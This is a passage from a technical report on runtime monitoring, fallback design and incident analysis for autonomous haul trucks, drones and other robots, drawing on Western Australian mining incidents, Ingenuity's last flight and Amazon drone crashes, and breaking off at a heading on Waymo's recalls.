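Half the episodes in that simulator test ended in a collision. At work, unusual events are much rarer, which changes what an alarm means. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is unusual, and a detector catches 95% of unusual frames but wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. The probability that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{0.95\times0.001}{0.95\times0.001+0.05\times0.999} \approx 2\%$$

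At one decision a second, an hour contains 3.6 unusual frames on average. The detector catches 3.4 of them and raises about 180 false alarms, or one every 20 seconds. Half its alarms would be right if it wrongly flagged only about one normal frame in 1,000. If a dust storm made half the frames unusual, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be right.

A team can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flags in a row or by combining sensors. If all errors were independent, and unusual conditions lasted at least three seconds, the effect would be large:

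| Rule for raising an alarm | Unusual cases caught | False alarms per hour | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector flags once | 95% | 180 | 2% |
| One detector flags three times in a row | 86% | 0.45 | 87% |
| Camera and lidar detectors both flag | 90% | 9 | 27% |
| Either the camera or the lidar detector flags | 99.75% | 351 | 1% |

In practice, errors tend to persist, because a shadow that causes a false flag now will probably cause another a second later. If each false flag has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the three-in-a-row rule still flags 115 normal frames an hour, and under 3% of its alarms are correct. Counting each unbroken run of flags as one alarm leaves about 23 false alarms an hour. Sinha and colleagues note that a vehicle usually meets only one kind of weather during a trip, so even errors caused by genuine shifts come in long runs.

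Waiting two extra seconds at 30 km/h also adds about 17 m to the truck's stopping distance. Ten decisions a second would shorten the wait, but consecutive frames would be more alike, so their errors would be less independent.

Detecting slow changes requires a longer filter. The detector should flag about 180 frames in a normal hour. If it flags 300, conditions have probably changed, even though no single flag is convincing. The standard deviation of the normal count would be about 13 with independent errors and about 38 with the persistent errors described above, so 300 would be unusual in either case. An hourly count could reveal the start of the wet season, but it would be too slow to warn of a boulder around the next bend.

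Combining sensors works best when different conditions cause their errors. Dust can affect the camera and lidar together, so both give false alarms at the same time. If the machine responds only when both detectors raise an alarm, it can also miss a fault in one sensor, such as oil smeared across the camera lens. A sensible compromise is for the machine to slow down when one detector raises an alarm and to require stronger evidence before stopping.

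### Judging a monitor by the failures it prevents

Recognising unusual data is only useful if it helps prevent a failure. Guérin and colleagues tested what a perfect detector of unusual data would achieve, using 27 image test sets and two networks. Even when the unusual images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most tests, because those errors occurred on familiar images. When the unusual images were distorted versions of familiar ones, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many distorted images that the networks had labelled correctly.

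Six real monitors also ranked differently depending on the measure used. A box-based monitor caught the most errors but did not stand out at recognising unusual data. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which examines how to set alarm thresholds, likewise defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the data are familiar.

Dario and colleagues applied this test to a network that finds runways in simulated images from a landing aircraft. The network made an error on 20% of 2,212 images. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against the operating limits, another checked simple image properties such as brightness, and a third used a feature box. Their results give these shares:

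| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Feature box | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

The combined monitors caught almost half the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Only the feature box did much better than chance on this test.

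On images distorted with the heaviest noise, however, the feature box caught only 6% of errors, while the image-property monitor caught all of them by rejecting every image. With a moderate frosted blur, the image-property monitor caught just 16% of errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another but reject too many good outputs for safety-critical use.

Some network errors do no harm, so Sinha and colleagues want monitors to account for how an error would affect the whole system's decisions. A drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar bird far away is in less danger than one that fails to detect a nearby tree. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) therefore measures accidents prevented as well as network errors detected. When a drone must choose an emergency landing site, for example, the useful comparison is between the sites it would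 select with and without the monitor, because a monitor that wrongly rejects a safe site may leave only a worse one.

There are still reasons to detect unfamiliar data. The team tested the machine and argued for its safety only under stated conditions. If those exclude thick smoke, one correct label in smoke does not show that the next will be correct. It is also hard to measure how many failures a monitor prevents in conditions nobody has met, because examples of those failures are scarce. A team can get some by testing the monitor on a season or site held out of training, and should repeat the test if the machine keeps learning while it works.

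A detector that raises too many false alarms to control the brakes can still help engineers choose which frames to label. In the earlier example, the 183 frames flagged in an hour include about 3.4 unusual ones, while 183 random frames would include about 0.2. Engineers who label the flagged frames would find unusual conditions almost 19 times as often as they would by labeling random frames.

And detection does nothing by itself: a driverless taxi once recognised flood water and drove on.

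### Choosing a fallback when stopping is dangerous

Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot must always choose some action, even when its monitor indicates that a learned component is unreliable. Stopping is often the obvious fallback, but it can be dangerous. A truck that stops beyond a blind bend may be hit from behind, and hard braking on a wet ramp may start a slide. A tractor should not stop in rising water or in the path of a fire.

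The right response depends on how likely the alarm is to be correct. If $q$ is that probability, the expected harm of an action $a$ is

$$H(a) = q\,h_{\text{real}}(a) + (1-q)\,h_{\text{false}}(a)$$

where $h_{\text{real}}$ and $h_{\text{false}}$ are the average harm when the danger is real and when it is not. Suppose a truck is descending a ramp with others behind it, and a safety team agrees on these scores (the figures are invented):

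| Action | Harm if danger is real | Harm if alarm is false | Expected harm at $q$ = 2% | Expected harm at $q$ = 87% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 2.0 | 87 |
| Slow down | 30 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 26 |
| Stop on the ramp | 10 | 5 | 5.1 | 9.4 |

Slowing down is best after a single flag, and stopping is best after three independent flags in a row. With these scores, the truck should slow down once $q$ passes about 0.3% and stop once $q$ passes about 19%. On an empty level road, a false stop would do much less harm, so the truck should stop at a lower $q$. The team therefore needs different rules for different parts of the route.

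It should then check four things about each fallback:

- **Working sensors.** If the camera is unreliable, the truck should not depend on it to find a parking place. It could stop at a surveyed bay using its position receiver and wheel sensors, provided those still agree.
- **Enough time.** A truck that needs 44 m to stop must start braking while it still has 44 m. If a remote operator takes ten seconds to respond, the truck travels 83 m at 30 km/h, so it needs a safe action of its own in the meantime.
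- **Somewhere safe to go.** The planner can keep the truck out of a narrow or flooded section unless it could cross or back out with a failed sensor.
- **Other machines.** One dust cloud may trigger alarms on 30 trucks. If they all stop where they are, they could block the road for an ambulance and overwhelm the control room.

A drone can stop in mid-air only temporarily, if at all. In *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021) considered a drone that loses navigation over a city and could come down on a busy road. Their emergency system uses a network to label the ground in camera images and a monitor to check the network. In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) compared a monitored landing system with opening a parachute as soon as a failure occurs, which slows the fall but does not control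 where the drone lands. They found the landing system much safer.

Software can also plan a fallback while the machine is running. Hodge and colleagues describe FORTRESS, which uses large pre-trained models to generate fallback goals and plans paths to them. It accepts a plan if it stays away from known failure states. This helps avoid recorded dangers, but a plan could still lead a truck onto a soft verge that nobody has recorded because no truck has sunk there. For a mine with fixed roads, surveyed stopping places are easier to test than newly generated plans.

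The team can test the whole response by deliberately triggering alarms on a closed site, including when a truck is halfway down the ramp or just before a bend, and on several trucks at once. The tests should include false alarms, because at the rates calculated above, false alarms will cause most of the trucks' fallbacks.

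## Failure categories that deployment revealed in mines, on farms and in flight

Mines in Western Australia must report certain incidents to the state's safety regulator, which publishes short summaries of them. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, looked for accident records in other countries too, but found detailed ones only in Australia. The state's summaries from January 2010 to May 2021 include 61 incidents with autonomous machines, 53 involving haul trucks and eight involving drill rigs.

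In 18 of the truck incidents, a manned vehicle entered an autonomous truck's path, and seven of these ended in a collision. In ten others, a truck lost traction on a wet road. Together these make up just over half of the truck incidents, and both kinds can happen without a mechanical or electrical fault. Such faults accounted for another ten. A few incidents had nothing to do with autonomy. In one, lightning struck an empty truck, causing a tyre to explode. Haight and Burgess-Limerick consider this accident less serious because of automation, since nobody was in the cab.

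### Slides on wet roads

On 25 July 2017, an empty autonomous truck was descending a curved ramp with a 7-degree slope (about 12%) at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost grip. The truck braked moderately and slowed to 9 km/h without leaving its lane. It then crossed the edge of its programmed path, which triggered an emergency stop, and slid left until it came to rest against the windrow, the bank of earth beside the road. The slide took nine seconds, the last four under emergency braking. Early findings were that someone had overwatered the ramp and that the truck had "operated as designed".

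Judging by the speeds and times, the emergency stop appears not to have helped. The truck lost 38 km/h in the first five seconds, a deceleration of about 2.1 m/s². If it was still moving at 9 km/h when the emergency braking began, it then slowed at only about 0.6 m/s², despite braking harder. These figures are rough because the truck may have picked up speed as it slid, but they are consistent with locked wheels. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* also suggests that emergency braking may not have been the best response to a slide.

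The designers had apparently assumed that a truck leaving its lane should stop as hard as it can. That makes sense on a dry road, but on a slick one a truck with locked wheels cannot steer. An emergency stop on a deliberately wetted ramp would probably have exposed the problem. There had already been a warning in February 2016, when a truck slid out of its lane on a freshly watered road, got back in and held its position for about 45 m, then drifted out again. A stop command made it brake heavily, and it slid another 20 m, stopping about 4 m outside its lane. In May 2018, a third truck slid down a wet ramp, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its side as it reached dry ground. The summaries do not name the mines, so it is unclear whether the operators of the later trucks knew about the earlier slides.

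Rain is harder to manage than water sprayed by a truck because it wets every road at once. On 16 March 2019, after heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine, an empty autonomous truck lost traction, left its lane and collided with a loaded one. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* gives their speeds as 14 km/h for the empty truck and 27 km/h for the loaded one. Nobody was nearby or hurt.

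*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) describes how driverless trucks at a Western Australian mine, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify as Jimblebar, coped with wet roads in the years before the collision. The trucks could not detect a wet road, so they relied on traction control and on people to set a lower speed limit for each affected section. A human driver would have noticed the rain, slowed down and warned the others by radio. In the early days, the speed limits also created a hazard, because a truck entering a 20 km/h zone would brake at once from 60 km/h, which could push it out of its lane, especially in the wet.

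The operation therefore assumed that staff would notice rain and react before the roads became dangerous. The mine could have tested this in dry weather by announcing a simulated cloudburst and timing how long the control room took to slow or stop every truck. According to Mining Technology, the state's 2015 code of practice said only that mines should suspend operations "during adverse weather", so each mine had to decide how much rain counted as adverse. The regulator told Fully Loaded, a trade publication, that it was critical for mines to verify local conditions.

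A lower speed limit might not have prevented the collision at Jimblebar if the empty truck was already doing only 14 km/h when it began to slide. A similar collision followed in February 2020, when an autonomous truck ran into the back of another on a ramp after rain at an open pit.

### Trucks that start moving again

In three serious incidents, trucks stopped when they lost their network connection, and the danger came when they started again. An obvious communications test, cutting the connection and checking that the truck stops, does not cover the restart.

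The first collision happened in February 2019 at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine. According to a news report that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, a truck stopped while reversing because it had lost its connection. When coverage returned, its lidar detected a parked truck behind it and it stayed where it was, but then it reversed into the parked truck. The company's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick disagree and suspect a communications error, though the public account does not explain why the truck moved.

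On 29 December 2019, a trailer that provided wireless coverage broke down at another Western Australian mine, and two trucks stopped. AMSJ's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks* reports that two operators assumed both trucks had lost their connection and went to recover them by hand. Both trucks were still connected. They had stopped because vehicles nearby had lost their connection, and the software keeps trucks out of a safety zone around any vehicle it can't track. As the operators were about to board, someone deactivated the last of those vehicles, which removed the zone. Both trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off on their previous assignments. One operator got into the cab and took control, while the other moved out of the way.

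Each truck had lights showing its mode, but the operators had not noticed them. In the mode shown, a truck may resume work at any moment, so nobody should approach it. The investigation also found that staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls, that earlier network trouble may have made people less wary, and that the trucks could not detect a person about to board. In its *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), the regulator, WorkSafe WA, told mines to define the states in which a truck is safe to approach and make them recognisable in the field.

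The remaining collision was at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. Mining Monthly's *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* reports that after the connection failed, an excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and got out. The connection came back while the operator was returning to the cab, and an autonomous truck hit the excavator.

At least the last two cases depended on the assumption that a truck could safely resume once the reason for stopping had gone, but people had moved in the meantime. A team could check this by stopping a truck, placing a dummy beside it and a soft obstacle behind it, and then restoring the connection. To reproduce the December incident, the team would also have to stop the truck indirectly, by disconnecting a nearby vehicle.

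Restarting an autonomous machine can be dangerous even with a person at the wheel. In October 2018, a worker restarted an autonomous truck and drove it manually up a ramp. The truck had not yet begun to broadcast its position, so another autonomous truck passing from behind received no warning and hit it. Nothing in the cab showed the driver that the broadcast was off.

### Manned vehicles in a truck's path

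A collision in August 2014, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick also place at Jimblebar, shows how hard it can be to separate human error from poor design. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the regulator WorkSafe WA, describes an autonomous truck that turned right at night to loop round to an excavator. The turn was in the control system, but nobody had signposted it or marked it on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water truck realised too late where the autonomous truck was going. The autonomous truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time, and the water truck's driver had minor injuries.

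The driver had a screen that showed the autonomous truck's path. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* classifies the case as a loss of situation awareness, meaning that the driver did not correctly understand what was happening. But the missing sign seems a better explanation, because a driver has no reason to check a screen for a junction that doesn't appear to exist. Someone could have found the fault by driving the route before its release and comparing every junction on the map with what was on the ground.

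Other drivers had trouble with the screen itself. One was zooming out to find a truck's path when the truck turned towards him. Another was looking at a screen mounted between the front seats, out of the driver's normal view. At an intersection one night in 2019, a lighting tower shone into a water truck's windscreen, and the driver misread the map and stopped 3 m from an autonomous truck. These problems would be fairly easy to find by having drivers use the screen at night on a closed site, with a floodlight in their eyes.

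A short trial is less likely to show how people's behaviour changes once they get used to the trucks. In January 2018, a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 m in front of a turning autonomous truck, which had to brake to a stop. The driver neither stopped nor reported it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop and crossed on purpose, which is a reasonable guess. They point out that the same manoeuvre could be fatal on a slippery road. The mine discovered the near miss only by replaying the truck's recordings, so searching the trucks' recordings for close passes would be a good way to find out whether other drivers do the same.

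Wrong information in the control system can also send one machine toward another. In May 2018, someone updated a drill rig's boundary incorrectly, and the rig crossed a line of cones into an area where people were drilling. Workers called the control room, and the rig stopped about 15 m from a manned drill.

In May 2019, an excavator moved into the slot where a semi-autonomous dozer was working at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales. A site rule forbade this, but no collision-avoidance system was operating. The dozer reversed into the excavator, pushed it about 1.5 m sideways, and kept hitting it while continuing toward its programmed position. It stopped about 14 seconds after the first impact. The trainee supervising three dozers from a remote station was trying to fix a fault on another one. A single test with a dummy obstacle in the slot would have shown that the dozer did not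 react to contact.

### Incident rates for manual and driverless trucks

These cases do not show whether autonomous trucks are more or less dangerous than manned ones, because the state's summaries omit the hours the trucks worked. Ten slides would be alarming in 100,000 hours of work but not in 50 million.

Pascoe and colleagues did have the hours for the mine they studied. They analysed 998 truck incidents from the 2014 to 2018 financial years, while the mine was changing from manual to driverless trucks. Driverless trucks had 866 incidents per million hours and manual trucks had 968. The hazards behind the incidents differed much more than the rates did:

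| Hazard | Manual trucks (566 incidents) | Driverless trucks (432 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver unaware of the situation | 140 | None |
| Heavy loading, or a blow from the excavator | 107 | 27 |
| Condition of the road | 32 | 116 |
| Machines cleaning up the loading area | 3 | 66 |
| Windrow or rock detected on the road | None | 47 |
| Loss of communications | None | 38 |

Removing the driver nearly eliminated injuries. Drivers were hurt in 136 incidents with manual trucks, while the driverless operation had three injuries, all to people attending to a truck. One technician put a hand into a spinning lidar that looked stationary. Drivers had also failed to give way to other trucks 74 times, which stopped once software gave each truck its own section of road.

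The autonomous trucks at the mines could not tell tumbleweed from a lane divider or an untracked vehicle, and some braked so suddenly for an object that they slid out of their lanes. Trucks could also slide out of their lanes when they lost their connection, because they stopped at once. Dozer operators cleaning up around an excavator were surprised when the software switched a truck's lane to their side.

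The difference between 866 and 968 is weak evidence that driverless trucks are safer. Even if every incident were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time, and incidents on wet days are not independent. The two operations probably also recorded different kinds of incidents. Software detects every time a driverless truck crosses its lane boundary, and such crossings made up 44% of the driverless incidents. A human driver who drifts half a metre and steers back is unlikely to report it.

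The incident rates that Pascoe and colleagues report are also inconsistent. Their annual rates for the whole mine range from 51 to 858 incidents per million hours, but their overall rate is 921. An average over the whole period cannot be higher than the worst year, so the two calculations must have used different hours or incidents. Both Haight and Burgess-Limerick and *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* repeat a reported 91% fall in incidents that is based on the same annual rates. That figure is unreliable until someone explains the discrepancy.

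When the researchers searched the mine's database for health and safety incidents, they missed a significant share of those involving driverless trucks because staff had recorded them as financial losses. A truck that slides into an embankment with nobody aboard may cost only money, but the same slide could kill someone in a passing pickup. A mine that wants to learn from these incidents should file them by what happened, regardless of the damage.

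Haight and Burgess-Limerick report a larger difference at Rio Tinto, which counted about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its manual ones. Most of the autonomous sites are in Australia, so other differences between the mines could explain part of the gap. Still, the figures are consistent with the end of give-way failures at the other mine, and together these results are reasonable evidence that automation reduces collisions between vehicles, though not that it reduces slides.

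Published accounts also vary widely in detail. One summary describes an autonomous drill rig that hit a parked vehicle but does not explain why its obstacle detection failed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 US incident reports from 2010 to 2020 and found none involving automated mining equipment. This may only be because few American mines used such equipment then.

A recent notice from the Western Australian regulator adds little. WorkSafe WA's *Incident Summary November 2025 edition* (2025), issued that December, covered traffic and vehicle interactions. The accompanying article, WorkSafe WA's *Traffic management and vehicle interaction*, highlights four incidents and mentions no autonomous truck in any of them, but four examples cannot show that incidents involving autonomous trucks have stopped. Dates on the regulator's website can also mislead, as the page about the 2014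 water-truck collision carries an update date of March 2025.

### Robotic mowers and hedgehogs

Robotic lawnmowers, like farm machines, need to cut vegetation without harming animals hidden in it. Many mowers detect obstacles by bumping into them. This works only if anything worth avoiding is heavy enough for the mower to detect and the bump does no harm.

In a 2021 study, the biologist Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues tested that assumption on 18 mower models, using hedgehogs that had already died. No mower detected a hedgehog without touching it, and none detected a young one weighing less than 200 g. Some models badly damaged the bodies, while others consistently left them unharmed, so better designs were already available.

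Manufacturers could have run the same test before selling the mowers if they had listed small animals among the hazards. The experiment cannot measure how often mowers injure hedgehogs in real gardens, where a live animal may move away. But hedgehogs often curl up instead of running when threatened. They are active mostly at night, so a rule against mowing after dark would reduce the risk even from a mower that can't detect them.

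### Ingenuity's last flight

NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity estimated its motion by following small features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory designed this system for flat ground with plenty of texture, such as pebbles. They planned at most five flights, but Ingenuity made 72.

The last flight of NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to determine its location after an emergency landing. It climbed to about 12 m over sand ripples with very few features for its camera to track. In findings published that December, NASA's investigators said that navigation errors most likely made the helicopter land while moving sideways, so that it hit a sloping ripple and tilted sharply. They think this sudden movement overloaded the rotor blades and broke them. They had limited data and could not inspect the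 wreck, so they did not rule out other explanations.

The same weakness appeared in the forest tests by Boxan and colleagues, where snow removed most of the nearby points that camera-based methods track. Engineers could have exposed it in Ingenuity by running the navigation software on images of smooth sand and counting the features it found. A failed test would not necessarily have been a reason to ground the helicopter, which by then had far exceeded its planned life, could not be retrieved, and could leave the sand only by flying. A company whose drone flies over people or property would have to weigh the same result very differently.

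### Delivery drones in light rain

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other in light rain at a test site in Oregon. According to US National Transportation Safety Board findings that Bloomberg reported in 2025, the drones' lidar sensors gave false readings. As a result, the software registered a landing and switched off the motors while the drones were still roughly 60 m up.

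An earlier Amazon drone had switches on its landing gear that confirmed contact with the ground, but the MK30 did not. A software update had also made the lidar more likely to give false readings in rain. Amazon rejected the suggestion that the old switches would have prevented the crashes, but they would have provided a way to detect ground contact that did not depend on the lidar.

Amazon could have found the fault without flying by spraying water in front of the sensors after the update and checking whether the software reported a landing. The crashes happened during testing, where failures should happen, but Amazon had already begun using the model for customer deliveries.

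### Sorting the cases by cause

The table gives each case a main cause, then names another that contributed:

| Case | Main cause | Also involved |
|---|---|---|
| Slide on the overwatered ramp, 2017 | Ground contact | Specification: emergency braking whenever a truck left its lane |
| Collision in rain at Jimblebar, 2019 | Ground contact | Specification: no stated rain limit in the code of practice |
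| Trucks that moved as people boarded, 2019 | Communications | People's behaviour: operators missed the mode lights |
| Truck that hit an excavator at Goonyella | Communications | People's behaviour: the operator had left the cab |
| Water-truck collision, 2014 | Specification: a junction released without a sign | People's behaviour: the driver did not know the truck's path |
| Light vehicle that crossed in front of a truck, 2018 | People's behaviour | None reported |
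| Dozer that hit an excavator at Wilpinjong, 2019 | People's behaviour | Specification: no working collision avoidance |
| Mowers and hedgehogs | Perception | Specification: small animals left out |
| Ingenuity's last flight | Perception | Specification: navigation designed for textured ground |
| Delivery drones in rain | Perception | Specification: no independent check for landing |

A specification gap appears in most rows because almost any failure can be described as a missing requirement. It is therefore a poor choice of main cause unless the sensors, tyres, network and people all did what the designers expected. Calling every case a specification gap would put them all in one category without suggesting a remedy.

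Failures with the same specific cause may still belong in different categories, because they may need different remedies. Changing how trucks brake in a slide might have helped on the ramp in 2017 but done nothing at Jimblebar, where the roads needed to close sooner. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* instead groups the slides under a lack of awareness of the environment. That suggests a third remedy, measuring grip before the truck reaches the ramp, as in the earlier hazard analysis. The 18 conflicts with manned vehicles also need splitting, since a new sign would not stop a driver who crosses in front of trucks on purpose.

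The communications cases may share a remedy, which is to keep a truck that has stopped unexpectedly from moving until someone has confirmed that the area is clear. This rule would be easy to add to the software, but it would cause repeated delays at a mine whose network drops out several times a shift. Staff under pressure to restart 30 trucks might also start confirming without looking.

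## Turning failures into fixes and checking that they hold

Sorting incidents by cause is useful only if it leads to a fix that also works on the next incident. The usual steps are to save the machine's logs, reconstruct the event, classify the failure, search the fleet's data for similar cases, choose a fix, retest, and release the new version in stages.

### From the log to a remedy

Suppose a haul truck slides on a damp ramp and stops a metre outside its lane. To explain the slide, engineers need the video, the network's labels, the paths that the planner compared and the penalty it gave each one, the brake commands, the wheel speeds, and the versions of the software and map. If the log leaves out the penalties, engineers can see that the truck did not slow down, but not why it didn't. The truck can hold the last few minutes of data in memory and save them permanently after wheel slip,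 hard braking or a close pass, so that the record includes near misses as well as collisions.

Engineers then synchronize all the data to one clock, since an error of a tenth of a second misplaces the truck by 0.8 m at 30 km/h. Next they can replay the event in a simulator, replacing one component's output at a time with the right answer. If the truck still slides with perfect labels, more labelled images won't help. If it stays in its lane once the controller uses the true grip, the missing information was grip. The result depends on how accurately the simulator models the ground, so engineers should also measure grip on the real ramp.

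To estimate how often the problem occurs, the team has to search the fleet's logs for similar cases, including those in which nothing went wrong. It could look for wheels turning more slowly than the truck is moving, or for images whose features resemble those from the original slide. Suppose the logs contain 50,000 descents, and the search finds 900 on wet ramps, 18 of which ended in a slide. The failure rate is then 1 in 50 exposures, where an exposure is one occasion when a machine meets the condition.

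The search will also miss some wet descents, and people can estimate how many by checking a random 500 of the other 49,100 descents. If four were wet, the search missed about 390, although with only four examples the true number could be from about 100 to 1,000. A search that relies on wheel slip will mostly miss the wet descents that went well, so the true failure rate would be lower than 1 in 50.

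The cause then determines which remedies could work:

| Remedy | When it suits | Example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training data | The network mislabels something that the sensors show clearly | Images of parked vehicles in sunlit dust | Accuracy falls on other images |
| A new rule | The system recognises the danger but responds badly | Never enter water of unknown depth | Another rule overrides it |
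| A new sensor | The existing sensors don't measure what matters | A sensor on the water truck's spray valve | It misses water from other sources |
| Tighter operating limits | No other remedy is ready | Close the ramp after rain | Nobody notices the condition in time |

Tighter limits are usually the quickest remedy to apply, and they can protect people while engineers work on a better one.

### Sorting failures with language models

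A large fleet can produce more failure logs than people have time to read. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) describes a way to sort these logs without defining the categories beforehand.

Their program starts at the moment of failure and steps backwards and forwards through the video. It keeps an image only if it differs enough from the last one it kept. To compare images $i$ and $j$, it uses their feature vectors $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ from CLIP, a model trained on images and text:

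$$\text{sim}(i,j)=\frac{\phi_i\cdot\phi_j}{\lVert\phi_i\rVert\,\lVert\phi_j\rVert}$$

A vision-language model uses the selected images to suggest a likely cause of the failure. A language model then groups all the explanations into categories. Because the groups depend on the prompt's wording, the program repeats this step with several wordings and has the language model merge the results. The language model then assigns each failure to all matching categories and flags any that fit none. The flagged failures are worth reviewing by hand, since they may be the first examples of a new kind of failure.

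Gupta and colleagues tested the method on RoboFail, a set of recordings of robots failing at kitchen tasks, for which experts had already defined eight categories. A language model scored the similarity $S_{ij}$ between each discovered category $i$ and each expert category $j$, from 0 to 1. With $L$ discovered and $N$ expert categories, the two main measures are

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \max_j S_{ij} \qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_i S_{ij}$$

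Coverage was 1.0, so every expert category had a full match. Precision was 0.92, and the harmonic mean of the two was 0.958. Single runs without the merging step averaged 0.849, slightly below the 0.875 of an older method that used topic modelling to form groups and a language model to label them. The language model that formed the categories also scored them, which may have inflated the scores.

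The explanations of individual failures were less reliable, agreeing with the experts' in 76% of the simulated recordings and 57% of the real ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the models can produce plausible but wrong causes, and that the same logs can be sorted into several reasonable sets of categories. A slide on wet clay and a slide after a brake fault may look identical on video, so a mine should also give the model the wheel speeds and brake commands. In the kitchen tests, the model received the robot's planned actions for a similar reason.

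The categories were useful for choosing training data. In a simulated office, the method sorted a wheeled robot's collisions into groups such as thin protruding objects, featureless walls and narrow gaps. The researchers collected 40,000 extra training samples in places with those features and retrained the robot, and its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. With the same number of samples spread evenly over the building, it fell only to 34%. This is good evidence for targeted collection, though it comes from one simulated robot whose failure rate remained high.

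Listing the categories in a runtime monitor's prompt also raised its F1 score, from 54% to 71% on dashcam videos of crashes and near misses and from 70% to 78% on videos from a separate dataset. The warnings came 0.6 seconds ahead on average. A truck at 30 km/h travels 5 m in that time.

### How broad a category should be

Sorting failures by cause helps a team choose a fix, but the category can be too narrow for judging whether the fix worked. Suppose a truck slides on a wet ramp, and the team traces the slide to a missing report from the spray valve. They fix the valve's sensor and test it by spraying the ramp, and every test passes. A month later a pipe bursts above the ramp, and another truck slides. The team had closed the category "missing spray report", but trucks were still driving too fast onto ramps that were wet from other sources.

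It is safer to label each failure's cause, such as the missing report, separately from the dangerous behaviour, such as "a truck enters a ramp faster than it can stop there". Engineers can then use the cause to choose a remedy and the behaviour to choose what to test afterwards. The description of the behaviour should leave out the cause, so that the tests include rain, burst pipes and spilled water from the start.

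A label that is too broad doesn't help either. "Unsafe speed", for example, would also cover failures involving dust, blind bends and worn brakes, and no test programme could show that all of them had been eliminated.

### Forgetting after retraining

Retraining a network on its failures can make it worse at things it used to do well. The effect is called forgetting, and it happens because the same internal numbers, or weights, serve old and new examples alike. Let $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ be the training errors on the two sets. A small training step of size $\eta$ that lowers $L_{\text{new}}$ changes the other by about

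$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

Training on the new examples also improves the network's performance on the old ones if the gradients from the two sets point in similar directions, but worsens it if they point in opposite directions. For example, a network that learns from new ramp images to label dark, shiny ground "wet" may start to label shaded gravel the same way, unless the training also includes shaded gravel.

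The simplest precaution is to mix old examples into the new training data. Rare categories need extra copies, because otherwise thousands of ordinary images will outweigh them. Engineers can also penalise changes to the weights that matter most for older examples, or leave the network unchanged and add a separate detector for the new problem. Even with these precautions, the system may still get worse at something. Gupta and colleagues do not report whether their retrained robot lost accuracy anywhere else.

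A team needs regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the old one did. The team should run both versions on the same recordings and list every case that only the old version got right. Suppose the error rate on 10,000 images falls from 2% to 1.1%. The new version may have corrected 120 errors on other images and introduced 30 on images of shaded boulders. If the set contains 300 images of shaded boulders, the error rate on them has risen by ten percentage points, even though the overall rate fell.

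A handful of examples per category is not enough to check that a fix holds. With five recordings of a rare situation, a version that fails one time in five would pass all five about a third of the time. Simulated variations can add more examples, as long as the simulator reproduces whatever caused the failure.

### How many exposures a retest needs

If the old failure rate was 1 in 50 exposures, a tenfold improvement means 1 in 500. By the rule of three, supporting that claim with 95% confidence takes about

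$$3 \times 500 = 1{,}500$$

exposures without a failure. After 150 clean exposures, the team could claim only that the rate is below the old 1 in 50. Even a fix that cut the rate a hundredfold, to 1 in 5,000, would produce at least one failure in 1,500 exposures about a quarter of the time.

As with operating hours, the mix of conditions matters. If only 150 of the 1,500 descents were in rain, the clean record shows only that the failure rate in rain is below 1 in 50, which is no better than the average before the fix. Fifty trucks passing the same puddle in an hour also should not count as fifty exposures.

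A team can first replay the original event, then test the new version on similar cases that it kept out of the retraining. Next, it can repeat the descent on a closed site and then release the new version to a few trucks. If each truck makes four wet descents on a wet day, ten trucks need about 38 wet days to reach 1,500 descents, and 50 trucks need about eight. The length of each stage should therefore depend on the number of wet descents rather than the number of days, since two dry weeks would add none. While only some trucks have the new version, the team can compare them with the others in the same weather, and it should keep the old version ready in case the new one does worse.

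### Waymo's recalls

Few companies publish enough about their fixes for outsiders to follow them. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, is an exception because it must report safety defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. The reports give Waymo's own account of the causes.

#### School buses

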